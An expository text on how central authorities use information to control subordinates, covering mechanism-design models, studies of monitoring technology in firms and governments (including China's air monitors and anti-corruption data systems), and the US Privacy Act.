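Glushkov and Beer wanted to bring more information to the centre. From the 1970s, economists used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to study how a centre can use information and how its subordinates respond. Roger Myerson and, later, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how a centre can win obedience by choosing what to tell people. Philippe Aghion, Jean Tirole and Wouter Dessein studied how a centre's control affects what its subordinates learn and report.

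### A mediator who tells each person only his own part

In *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, Myerson (1982) considers a centre whose subordinates know things it does not and take actions it cannot see. He proved that the centre can use a mediator, who asks each subordinate for everything he knows and then tells him only what to do, to reach any outcome it could reach through meetings, questionnaires, several rounds of letters or any other arrangement. Economists call this the revelation principle.

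To prove this, suppose that under some existing arrangement a governor who collects 100 in taxes always reports 80 and keeps 20. The mediator can promise to treat a report of 100 as if it were 80. The governor still keeps 20, so he has no reason to lie. The centre gets the true figure, but only by promising not to take full advantage of it.

The subordinates must also be willing to follow their instructions. For each instruction a subordinate might receive, this requires

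average payoff from obeying ≥ average payoff from doing anything else,

where he takes the average over all the situations in which he would have received that instruction. If he also knew which situation he was in, he would make the comparison separately for each one, and he might disobey in some of them. If he knows only the instruction, a gain in one situation can make up for a loss in another. A centre that tells him less therefore has fewer conditions to satisfy.

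Suppose two neighbouring governors can each send grain to a hungry city or hold it back. If both hold back, the city riots and both lose their posts. Their payoffs are as follows, with governor A's first.

| | B sends | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A holds back | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The centre wants both governors to send. If it openly orders both to send, each will hold back and let the other feed the city, because a governor gets 5 that way and only 4 if both send. With open orders, the best the centre can do for them is to name one sender each time, which gives each governor an average of 3 if they take turns.

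A mediator can do better by choosing one of three plans with equal probability: both send, only A sends, or only B sends. He tells each governor only his own instruction. A governor told to send knows the other is equally likely to send or hold back. He expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 if he obeys and ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 if he doesn't, so he has no reason to disobey. A governor told to hold back knows the other will send, so he obeys and gets 5 rather than 4. Both now send one time in three, and each governor averages 3.33.

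This works only if the governors cannot compare their orders. If both are ordered to send and each learns of the other's order, each will want to hold back. Talking may not reveal the orders, because either governor would gain by claiming he had been told to hold back, but they could show each other the letters. The Yongzheng emperor prevented this by making his officials return every letter on which he had written comments.

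Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) extends the analysis to events that unfold over time. The mediator can give each person his instructions one stage at a time, as Bagaeus did with his letters at Sardis. In the stricter version, nobody may expect to gain at any stage by lying or disobeying, so the last instruction has to be acceptable to someone who has carried out the earlier ones. Later work found that with several stages and several subordinates, a mediator who collects full reports and sends back only instructions does not always achieve everything a more complicated arrangement could.

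The mediator in these models has no interests of his own and always follows his rule. The Tang emperors' eunuchs and Stalin's assistant Poskrebyshev held a similar position, but nothing guaranteed that they would be neutral.

### Winning obedience with true reports

A centre can also gain obedience by choosing how carefully to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge, who can easily be recast as a centre and an official. The official wants to carry out justified orders and refuse unjustified ones. Both know that 30 orders in 100 are justified, but neither can tell which without an investigation. The centre wants the official to obey every order, but he obeys only if an order is at least 50 per cent likely to be justified. The centre chooses how to investigate, tells the official the method and must report the result honestly.

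Without an investigation, the official refuses every order. After a thorough one, he obeys only the 30 in 100 that are justified. The centre can get him to obey more by using a lax test that passes every justified order and three sevenths of the unjustified ones. The test then passes 30 justified and 30 unjustified orders. Each order that passes is 50 per cent likely to be justified, which is enough for him to obey all 60. The centre has told him nothing false. He knows that the test is lax and that half the orders he carries out are unjustified, but he cannot tell which ones.

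If m is the share of orders that are justified and t is the certainty the official requires, the centre can get him to obey a share of

m / t

whenever m is below t. To do this, it passes a share m(1 − t) / [t(1 − m)] of the unjustified orders. With m at 30 per cent, the results are:

| Certainty the official requires | Unjustified orders that pass | Orders he obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | 100% |
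| 50% | 43% | 60% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% |

The official who needs to be only 30 per cent sure obeys without any investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that when two sides have more similar aims, the side with the information may reveal less. The centre therefore has little reason to inform an official who already trusts it.

The centre gets the whole benefit of the test's information, and the official who requires a 50 per cent chance that an order is justified gains nothing. Without the test, he would refuse all 100 orders and be right about the 70 unjustified ones. With the lax test, he is right about 30 of the 60 orders he obeys and all 40 he refuses, which again makes 70.

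In Robertson's version of the example, the judge is loss-averse and particularly dislikes convicting an innocent person. If a wrongful conviction hurts her twice as much as a correct decision pleases her, she requires 75 per cent certainty, and the prosecutor gets 40 convictions in 100 instead of 60. The prosecutor also needs to know exactly how much certainty she requires, because the best test leaves the judge, or the official, only just willing to act. If the test were designed for an official who requires 50 per cent certainty, one who requires 51 per cent would refuse all 60 orders.

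The test works only if the centre commits itself to it, because the centre would like to pass even the orders that fail. If the official thinks it can do so secretly, he learns nothing from a pass and refuses every order. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of such commitments. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the accused, and leading medical journals publish a drug trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A somewhat weaker commitment also works. The centre may withhold a result if the official knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it does report, because he will then treat silence as bad news.

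The official must also have no other source of information. Suppose a local informant, who is right four times in five, tells him whether each order is justified. Of the 60 orders that pass the test, the informant approves 24 justified and 6 unjustified ones. The official obeys those 30 and refuses the rest, so obedience falls by half. If the centre knows about the informant, it can recommend a small group of orders strongly and a larger group weakly, but he still obeys only about 43 in 100. He would obey 38 if the centre told him nothing and he relied on the informant.

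Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends easily to several officials if each cares only about his own decision, or if the centre reports to all of them publicly. It is much harder to apply when the officials care about one another's actions and the centre tells each something different, as the mediator did with the governors and their grain.

### Why a closely watched subordinate stops looking

Myerson's mediator works with what people already know, and the centre with the lax test can learn as much or as little as it likes without effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, gathering information takes effort, and a subordinate puts in less as the centre becomes better informed.

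A centre and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike. At least one would be a disaster, so anyone who knows nothing about them prefers to do nothing. The subordinate investigates, and with probability e, which measures his effort, he learns what every project is worth. The centre investigates separately and learns the same with probability E. If the centre is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth b to him, and the centre approves because his choice will usually benefit it somewhat.

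His effort makes a difference only when the centre is ignorant, which happens with probability 1 − E. If effort costs him e²/2, so that each further bit of effort costs more than the last, he chooses e to maximise (1 − E) × e × b − e²/2. The answer is

e = (1 − E) × b.

If b is 0.8 and the centre is informed one time in five, the subordinate chooses an effort of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the centre is informed nine times in ten, he chooses only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because he knows the centre will nearly always decide without him.

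The effect on the centre depends on how closely its interests match the subordinate's. Suppose the centre's favourite project is worth 1 to the centre, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.9 to the centre on average if their interests are close and 0.5 if they are not. The table leaves out the burden of the centre's enquiries.

| Chance the centre is informed (E) | Subordinate's effort (e) | Chance that anyone is informed | Value to centre, close interests | Value to centre, divergent interests |
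|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When a subordinate's interests are close to the centre's, a centre that watches him does worse than one that knows nothing, unless it is informed more than about 61 per cent of the time. At intermediate levels of information, it knows enough to discourage him but not enough to do without him. When their interests diverge, the centre gains from every improvement in its knowledge, because it loses half the project's value whenever the subordinate chooses.

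Aghion and Tirole distinguish this case from ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong. A governor who might divert 20 from the tax receipts is less likely to do so when the chance of detection rises, and the caliph loses nothing by watching the treasury. But if the postmaster's letters also let the caliph decide where to dig the next canal, the governor has less reason to find out where it would do the most good.

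A superior may promise not to interfere so that a subordinate will work harder, but he knows that once she is informed she would rather overrule him. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she can make the promise believable by taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise. They find that the best size for an organisation always leaves her overloaded. She would lose money on the last subordinate she hires if the others worked no harder as a result, but they do, because she has less time to check them. Planning to take her afternoons off would not have the same effect, since she could always change her plans. A patient superior can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters.

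Paying a subordinate for measurable results can also give it more reason to investigate and the centre less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to judge.

The centre could also give the subordinate the formal right to decide. It could then no longer overrule him, and his effort would be (1 − βE) × b, where β is the share of b that he gets from the centre's favourite project. With β at 0.5 and E at 0.9, his effort rises from 0.08 to 0.44. But when their interests diverge, the value to the centre falls from 0.90 to 0.72, so a very well-informed centre keeps the decision even though doing so reduces the subordinate's initiative.

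Authority also affects what a subordinate will share before anyone investigates. If he knows something that would make the centre's enquiries easier, he gains from sharing it only when β is greater than e, that is, when he would lose less from the centre's choice than from failing to learn anything himself. An energetic official whose wishes differ from the centre's therefore keeps quiet. An official who has nearly given up investigating has little authority left to protect and may tell the centre what he knows.

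Laboratory experiments give the model some support. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening had people play for money in a game based on it. Many who held authority kept it even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Many subordinates worked less than their own earnings justified, so losing control seems to have discouraged them more than the model predicts.

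### When the centre should hand over the decision

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) assumes that the subordinate is already informed and considers how the centre can best use what the subordinate knows. The centre can ask him for a report and decide for itself, or let him decide. Dessein builds on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the informed party can say anything without direct penalty and nobody can check whether it is true.

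Suppose a governor knows how much money his province needs. The centre knows only that the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that he always wants 10 more than the right amount. If he decides, he spends 10 too much. If the centre asks him for a figure, he will exaggerate, and the centre will discount whatever he says. He can credibly give only a rough answer, "low" or "high". He says "low" if the right amount is below 30, and the centre gives him 15. Otherwise he says "high" and gets 65. When the right amount is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is 25 away from either grant. He therefore prefers 15 when the right amount is lower and 65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

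To compare the two methods, the model squares each error, so that large mistakes count for more than small ones. If the governor's bias is d and he can credibly distinguish N grades, the average squared error is

d² if he decides, and 10,000 / (12N²) + d²(N² − 1) / 3 if he reports.

N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)d is less than 100. The table gives the square root of each average, a measure of the typical error.

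| How much more the governor wants | Grades he can credibly report | Typical error if he reports | Typical error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 24.7 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 28.9 | 30 |

A small disagreement damages the governor's reports much more than his decisions. The centre should let him decide unless his bias exceeds about 29, by which point his reports are worthless and the centre does better to give every province 50. Dessein's general rule is that a centre should delegate when the conflict of interest is small compared with its own uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the centre worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that the centre sometimes does best by giving the decision to an intermediary.

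This conclusion depends on the details of the model. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that reports can become more useful when the centre is unsure which way its subordinate is biased, or when the subordinate dislikes lying. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* adds a senior official who filters a junior's reports before the minister sees them. If the two officials have opposite biases, the junior can be more candid, and over some range of disagreement the minister does better to keep the decision. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert also chooses what to learn. An expert who makes the decision learns only what serves himself, but one who has to persuade someone else may gather information that is useful to both.

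The centre may also be able to share control over a decision. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that sharing control gets the centre better reports when the activities involved make each other more valuable, and worse reports when they can replace each other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, show that a greater need for coordination makes division managers' reports to one another more informative and their reports to head office less so. Letting managers coordinate among themselves can therefore be better than centralizing decisions even when coordination is extremely important, which counts against a strict hub-and-spoke structure.

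A centre can also limit the subordinate's options in advance. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment, a worker knows which of three projects suits the circumstances, but a manager does not. If their interests agree 60 per cent of the time, a manager who lets a selfish worker choose freely earns 60 on average, while one who always orders the project that is safest for her when their interests conflict earns 64. A manager who rules out only the project that would hurt her most in a conflict, and lets the worker choose between the other two, earns 70.

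Managers in the experiment did restrict workers more tightly when the two sides' interests diverged more. But their choice between delegating and asking for a report showed no significant trend as interests diverged, and they often kept the decision. Keeping it worked better than the simplest theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their reports mainly when interests differed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that a few managers who took reports at face value may have made honesty more worthwhile for everyone.

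### What keeps a controlled institution productive

A centre can hide its purposes from an official, or prevent him from comparing orders with his colleagues, and still leave him a reason to know his province well. He loses that reason if the centre overrules him whenever it can. In these models, the centre therefore does better to watch closely for theft and other known offences, rule out a few ruinous choices in advance, and accept what its subordinates decide within those limits.

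A drawback of secrecy is that it makes other sources more valuable to the people it is meant to keep uninformed. The official facing the lax test was right about 70 orders in 100, and his informant would raise that to 88. He would put some effort into finding such an informant, and the centre would then have to look for the informant too. Downs's law of counter control predicts a similar contest.

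Each of these methods also requires the centre to commit to limits on its own actions. The mediator must not take advantage of a governor who has reported honestly, and the centre must not pass an order that has failed its test. A superior has to leave her subordinates alone even when she could improve on their choices, and a ruler who has delegated a budget must not take it back when he dislikes the result. Such promises are hard to make for a ruler who can change any rule at will. This is also why Myerson's leader needs a court that could remove him.

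A centre with very good information may think it needs none of this, because at an E of 0.9 it earns almost as much from a subordinate with divergent interests as from a close ally. But neither subordinate knows much any more, and this hurts the centre in the one case in ten that it fails to understand. The subordinate then has only an 8 per cent chance of knowing what to do, compared with 80 per cent if the centre had never made enquiries of its own. If the centre's sources failed altogether, it would have to rely on him in every case until he had learned his job again.

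## What monitoring technology did to local autonomy, 1987 to 2026

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who can overrule her subordinates at any time gives them less reason to learn their jobs. Once computers could report on local work soon after it happened, researchers could start to measure how monitoring changed local decisions. Companies used such systems before most governments did, and some of the earliest cases come from American shops.

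### Head offices that planned the store's day

In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran about 500 shops from a small head office in Utah. Head office used a computer program and forecasts of customer traffic to tell each manager when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying in 1987 that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." The company also needed few layers of management between Fields and the shops, which left less room for control loss.

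The shops sold a narrow range of products to customers who came at fairly regular hours, so a program could predict much of what an experienced manager would have known. Head office took over the managers' decisions, but it is unclear whether it made better ones, because nobody compared these shops with similar ones whose managers made their own plans. The company lost a lot of money in 1988 after expanding too fast, so the loss is little evidence for or against the program.

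Walmart applied the same idea to thousands of products. From 1987 a private satellite network let its head office in Arkansas see what every store was selling. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating each store's orders and sharing the sales figures with suppliers. Managers at head office took over deciding what each store would stock and negotiated with the manufacturers, but store employees had better information for the decisions they still made. The company's founder, Sam Walton, wrote in his 1992 memoir that Walmart gave department heads their own cost and profit figures so that they could run their departments like small shops.

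Independent shopkeepers lost more than Walmart's own managers did. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) model a wholesaler who needs a shopkeeper because only she knows what local customers want. The two split the revenue equally, and each works less than would be best for both because the other takes half of what any extra effort earns. If the wholesaler can use data to learn what customers want, he can pay the shopkeeper for her time instead of sharing revenue. Their total gain, after subtracting the cost of their effort, then rises by a third, but her share falls from half to nothing.

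Brynjolfsson and Benzell give the example of Independence, Iowa, where a new Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year. The town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. They also report that small independent firms' share of American retail sales fell from 70 per cent in 1948 to 39 per cent in 1997. That period starts almost forty years before Walmart's satellite network, so information systems can explain only part of the decline.

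### Trucks that recorded their drivers

Trucking offers better evidence, because the US Census Bureau surveyed tens of thousands of trucks before and after monitoring became common. Some American truckers own their trucks, and others drive company trucks. An owner takes care of his truck because he pays for the damage. But he can also refuse a load, so a dispatcher who has found goods for the return trip may have to bargain with him, whereas she can assign them to a company driver.

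In the late 1980s trucking companies began to install on-board computers. The simplest kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, acceleration and fuel use, which the company could read when the truck came back. More expensive systems also showed where the truck was and carried short messages. A company could tell whether its drivers were wearing out the engine by speeding to make time for long breaks, so it had less need for drivers who owned their trucks and therefore had a reason to look after them.

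Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, compared 19,308 trucks from the 1987 survey with 35,204 from the 1992 survey. Hardly any trucks had computers in 1987. By 1992, almost 35 per cent of company-driven trucks on trips of 500 miles or more had one. Meanwhile, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent overall, and from 21.1 to 13.9 per cent among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from home.

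Other changes could have caused this decline, so Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance. Across these groups, a rise of 20 percentage points in the use of computers went with an 8 per cent fall in the share of owner-drivers, and a 15 per cent fall on long trips, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed undetected. Some types of cargo encourage the use of computers for reasons unrelated to drivers, such as the extra safety checks on dangerous chemicals. When Baker and Hubbard used cargo type to predict which groups would adopt computers, they found a larger effect. They conclude that computers account for between a quarter and a half of the overall decline.

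Company drivers also seem to have driven more carefully when their trucks had trip recorders. On long trips, recorders were associated with an extra 0.29 miles per gallon in company-driven trucks and 0.13 in trucks driven by their owners. Better maintenance should help both kinds of truck equally, so the 0.16 difference probably comes from how company drivers drove, although it is only marginally statistically significant.

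The ownership results are less certain for some groups. On short trips, greater computer use was associated with more owner-drivers, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to grouping together trucks that do different work. A simpler calculation covering all 3,676 groups showed no clear effect, but nearly half of those groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so the share of owner-drivers in them could not have fallen.

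Their companion article, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), looks at companies that can move goods in their own trucks or hire a trucking firm. Features of onboard computers that monitored drivers led more of these companies to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers coordinate trips led more of them to hire outside firms.

### Knowing the answer and asking for it

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) explains this kind of difference with a model in which a local manager can either learn how to handle a problem herself or ask head office what to do. She decides more things herself when technology makes learning easier, and refers more of them to head office when technology makes asking easier. The paper compares a nurse, who can now use a computer to diagnose illnesses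 that once needed a doctor, with an ambassador, who can now ask his foreign ministry about everything.

In a simple version of the model, the manager learns to handle the most common problems and refers the rare ones. Let k be the cost of learning to handle every problem, and c the cost of referring every problem to head office. If problems range from common to very rare, with their frequency falling steadily to zero, the cheapest arrangement has her handle a share of the problems equal to

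1 − (k / 2c)²,

as long as k is no more than twice c. With invented costs, the results are:

| Cost of learning (k) | Cost of asking (c) | Problems the local manager handles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 40 | 94% |
| 40 | 25 | 36% |
| 20 | 20 | 75% |

If both costs fall by half, local autonomy doesn't change. A study that only counted a company's computers could therefore find no effect on autonomy, even if the programs on them had large effects in opposite directions.

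To test the model, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 telephone survey of factory managers in the United States and seven European countries. The survey asked how much a manager could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They matched the answers for about 950 factories to records of the technology each company used. They chose enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a company's data on orders, stock, machines and staff in one system, as the technology that makes learning easier. They chose intranets as the technology that makes asking easier, and measured them by whether a company had private data lines between its sites.

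Managers had more autonomy in companies with ERP, by 0.19 of a standard deviation, and less in companies with intranets, by almost the same amount. The ERP difference would move an average factory from the 50th percentile of autonomy to about the 58th. On the factory floor, workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools had more control over their tasks and pace. Intranets seemed to reduce that control, but in the main analysis this effect could have been due to chance.

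The two technologies had opposite effects on central control, which counts against two rival explanations. Both should have increased central control if they mainly helped head office watch its managers, or reduced it if they mainly helped factories coordinate.

Showing that the technology caused the difference is harder, because companies that trust their managers might also buy different software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used companies' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, is based. European companies further from Walldorf were less likely to have ERP and gave their managers less autonomy. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines. Each method supported their theory, but when they combined the two, the effect of intranets was no longer statistically significant. The survey also recorded who made decisions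 but not how closely head office monitored them, and an ERP system can show head office the same figures it gives a factory manager.

### Phones in Paraguay and time stamps in India

Governments find it harder to replace staff than trucking companies do, so the officials who handle monitoring data can matter as much as the technology. Paraguay's agriculture ministry employs advisers who travel from farm to farm, where their supervisors can't see them. "Information Technology and Government Decentralization" (2021), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Nicholas Li and Laura Schechter, studies what happened when the ministry gave some of them phones that tracked their location.

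Before handing out the phones, the researchers asked each supervisor which advisers should get one first. They then assigned the phones at random, so only some of the supervisors' choices received one. The phones raised the share of farmers visited in the previous week by about 6 percentage points, or 22 per cent. The advisers whom supervisors had chosen responded more strongly than the others, so the supervisors knew something useful about which advisers needed monitoring.

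This knowledge matters most when phones are scarce. Suppose there are 100 advisers. With a phone, the 50 that supervisors would choose would each make four extra visits a month, and the other 50 would each make one. If there are 50 phones, the supervisors' choice produces 200 extra visits and a random choice produces about 125. If there are 100 phones, every adviser gets one, and the total is 250 regardless of who chooses. The ministry also needs its supervisors less if it can predict from its own records which advisers will respond. In this case, local managers kept a useful role in deciding how to monitor, even though the ministry had introduced the technology.

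A similar scheme in Rajasthan, in north-western India, failed because the local health administration gradually stopped enforcing it (Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, "Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse", 2008). Government nurses were often absent from village health centres, so the administration asked Seva Mandir, a charity, to record their attendance with machines that stamped the date and time. The administration promised to cut the pay of nurses absent on more than half of the monitored days and to suspend those who did not improve.

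Attendance rose sharply at first. After a few months, the health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they supposedly had other duties. Suppose a nurse misses five of eight monitored days, which should cost her some pay. If her superiors excuse three of those absences, only two count and she keeps her full pay, even though the machine still stamps the correct time whenever she uses it. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme no longer had any effect on attendance.

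Seva Mandir had more success with teachers in its own village schools. In "Incentives Work" (2012), Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan report that the charity gave teachers cameras with tamper-proof dates and had a pupil photograph the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. It paid teachers according to the number of days with valid photographs. These teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for teachers in similar schools without cameras. One difference between the two schemes was that the nurses had secure government jobs and the teachers did not. But Seva Mandir also controlled the pay and the exceptions in its own schools, while in the health centres it could only record attendance and pass on the results.

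### Air monitors that bypassed the city

China's central government judged city officials partly on their city's air quality, but the officials supplied the readings and could protect themselves by falsifying them. Under the old rules, a day counted as good if the level of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, was no higher than 150 micrograms per cubic metre. A city with a true level of 190 could have the day counted as good by reporting 141.

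The central government suspected tampering and introduced monitors that sent their readings automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the readings just before and just after the change. Real pollution varies with weather and traffic, but changing the monitors would not make it jump. In 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 immediately rose 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had hidden about a quarter of the pollution. Satellite measurements of haze, which city officials could not change, showed no similar jump.

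Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more pollution, and that online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring became automatic. The rise in searches suggests that false readings had led people to buy too little protection. The automatic monitors gave the central government more control over city officials and helped residents make better decisions.

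Accurate readings can also change what officials do about pollution. Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng report in "Informed Enforcement" (2024) that local officials took more action against polluting companies when a monitor was nearby, and that pollution fell. The effect came from officials whose careers depended on their performance, and it was stronger where they had less chance to manipulate the data.

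Some officials tampered with the air reaching the monitors instead. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted environmental officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitoring stations. The next year another court convicted 16 people from Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, for interfering with six stations about a hundred times. They had blocked the sensors and sprayed them with water on the orders of the head of the city's environmental bureau. The central government had taken over running its stations by then, but local people could still reach the sensors.

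### How China supervises its officials with data and AI

China's most ambitious known attempt to find corrupt officials by computer needed local cooperation, which it did not always get. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2019 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and party disciplinary bodies had begun testing a system called Zero Trust in 2012. It compared more than 150 government databases for signs such as an unusual bank transfer or a new house in a relative's name. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

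According to the report, Zero Trust had identified 8,721 officials who had taken bribes, misused public money or broken other rules. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The system had run in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country, and several of them had switched it off. Researchers blamed resistance from officials, and some local officials doubted they had a legal right to search the databases. The system also could not give reasons for flagging someone, so investigators had to find the evidence themselves. These claims rest on one newspaper's interviews, and the developers have published no figures on how often the system flagged innocent people.

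Most of the uses that Chinese agencies have since documented are simpler. Local branches of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's main anti-corruption body, compare lists of people who receive subsidies with registers of deaths, cars and companies. They also look for official fuel cards used while the official car was elsewhere, and for supposedly competing companies that submitted bids from the same computer. These checks need little or no AI. Each produces a specific discrepancy that investigators can ask an official to explain, which avoids Zero Trust's problem.

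Other central agencies also bypass local officials, as the air monitors did. Since 2012 large companies have sent their figures directly to the National Bureau of Statistics through an online system, although inspectors have caught local officials filling in the forms for them. The natural resources ministry uses satellite images to find illegal building on farmland, then requires local offices to explain what the images show. Auditors can demand electronic records under an audit law revised in 2021. That year the discipline commission began testing a phone platform that lets villagers look up subsidies and village accounts and send in complaints.

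Much of the evidence for these systems comes from the agencies themselves, which publicise their successes. The discipline commission announced in January 2026 that it and its local branches had punished about 983,000 people in 2025, up from 889,000 the year before. It breaks down its published totals by categories such as rank, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases began with a computer match rather than an ordinary complaint.

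After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful language model in January 2025 that anyone could run on their own computers, many local governments said they had installed it. That February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, presented 70 "digital employees" and claimed they had greatly reduced the time needed to check documents. Some discipline offices announced similar tools for searching regulations and drafting papers. These would help investigators with paperwork, but they are not evidence that a model can detect corruption or that leaders act on what it finds. National guidelines from October 2025 limit government use of such models to assisting officials and require agencies to keep secret material away from them.

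The central leadership has also found that local officials can satisfy a monitoring system without doing the work. By 2023 officials in towns and villages had to use so many apps that they spent much of their time checking in and uploading photographs to prove they had held a meeting or visited a household. Their superiors received more records but did not necessarily learn more about the villages. In December 2023 the party's internet commission issued rules against what it called "formalism at the fingertips". The rules told agencies to merge or close unnecessary apps and to stop ranking officials by how much they used them.

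### Where the decisions went

Monitoring led to central control most clearly when a machine recorded something the centre already cared about and the centre could act on the result without local help. A trucking company could read its own recorders and assign a load to its own driver. China's environment ministry could publish a reading without a mayor's permission. Mrs. Fields went further and took the decision away from the manager. That was easier in a cookie shop than it would be in a district dealing with floods, land disputes and a failing hospital.

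Local decisions improved when the technology informed the people who had to make them, as ERP did for factory managers and the air monitors did for people buying masks. In Paraguay, supervisors could also have given the phones to the advisers who would respond most to them. The centre did not have to give up its own access to the data in any of these cases. But a head office that used the same system to approve every purchase would give its managers the weak incentives that Aghion and Tirole describe.

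Evasion was most successful when the people being monitored, or sympathetic superiors, could change what counted as a violation or had access to the equipment. The Rajasthan administration excused the nurses' absences, officials in Linfen sprayed the sensors, and several Chinese counties turned off Zero Trust. More accurate machines would have helped little in Rajasthan, because the administration already had an accurate record of absences and chose not to use it.

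## Laws that keep government data apart, and their test in the United States, 1974 to 2026

Officials in Rajasthan and Linfen kept the centre from using information that it was entitled to collect. Some democracies impose a similar limit on themselves, through laws that stop a government from combining information it already holds. A tax office may have records of a woman's income, a public hospital records of her illnesses, and an election office a record of her address, but the law keeps any one official from seeing all three.

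Dividing the records also divides power over the person they describe. Suppose an official wants all three records so that he can punish her for criticising the president. If each office has an even chance of helping him, he succeeds one time in eight, compared with one time in two if a single database holds everything and he needs only one agreement. Every office that refuses also knows what he asked for. This holds only if the offices decide independently. If the president can dismiss all three heads, a refusal may not last long. An office that answers to different voters, such as the election office of an American state, is a more reliable obstacle.

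A legislature can also remove the protection when the government most wants the records. Congress suspended the confidentiality of the American census during the Second World War. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. Separation is not the only protection against abuse, however. Denmark has given every resident a number since 1968 and uses it to link its registers, and it remains one of the freest countries in the world.

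### What American agencies may not tell one another

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate. The act relied on a 1973 report by a government advisory committee. The Department of Justice describes the report as the first comprehensive study of the risks that electronic records posed to privacy. The committee thought an office should need a person's consent before using their information for a new purpose.

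The Privacy Act, as the Department of Justice describes it, bars a federal agency from disclosing a record from a "system of records" to anyone, including another agency, unless the person it concerns consents in writing or one of twelve exceptions applies. The act's definitions, in the US Code on GovInfo, limit a system of records to files that an agency searches by name, number or some other personal identifier.

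The exceptions are wide. An agency's own employees may see a record if they need it for their duties. The agency may also disclose it for a "routine use", meaning any use compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. To create a routine use, an agency must publish a notice and allow thirty days for comments, but it does not need anyone's approval. EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a history by a privacy campaign group, traces this exception to the House of Representatives' version of the bill. Other exceptions cover court orders, Congress and written requests from law enforcement agencies.

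The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and its limits on disclosure do not bind state governments. People entitled to damages must receive at least $1,000, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that they must first prove an actual loss. Someone whose file merely went to the wrong office will usually find such a loss hard to prove.

Agencies soon began comparing whole lists by computer, for example to find federal employees who were also drawing welfare, and they generally called this a routine use. Congress responded in 1988 with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, agencies that want to match records must sign a written agreement, estimate the costs and savings, and get approval from a Data Integrity Board in each agency. They must also notify people that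 their records may be matched. If a match suggests that someone is cheating, the agency must verify the finding and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting off payments.

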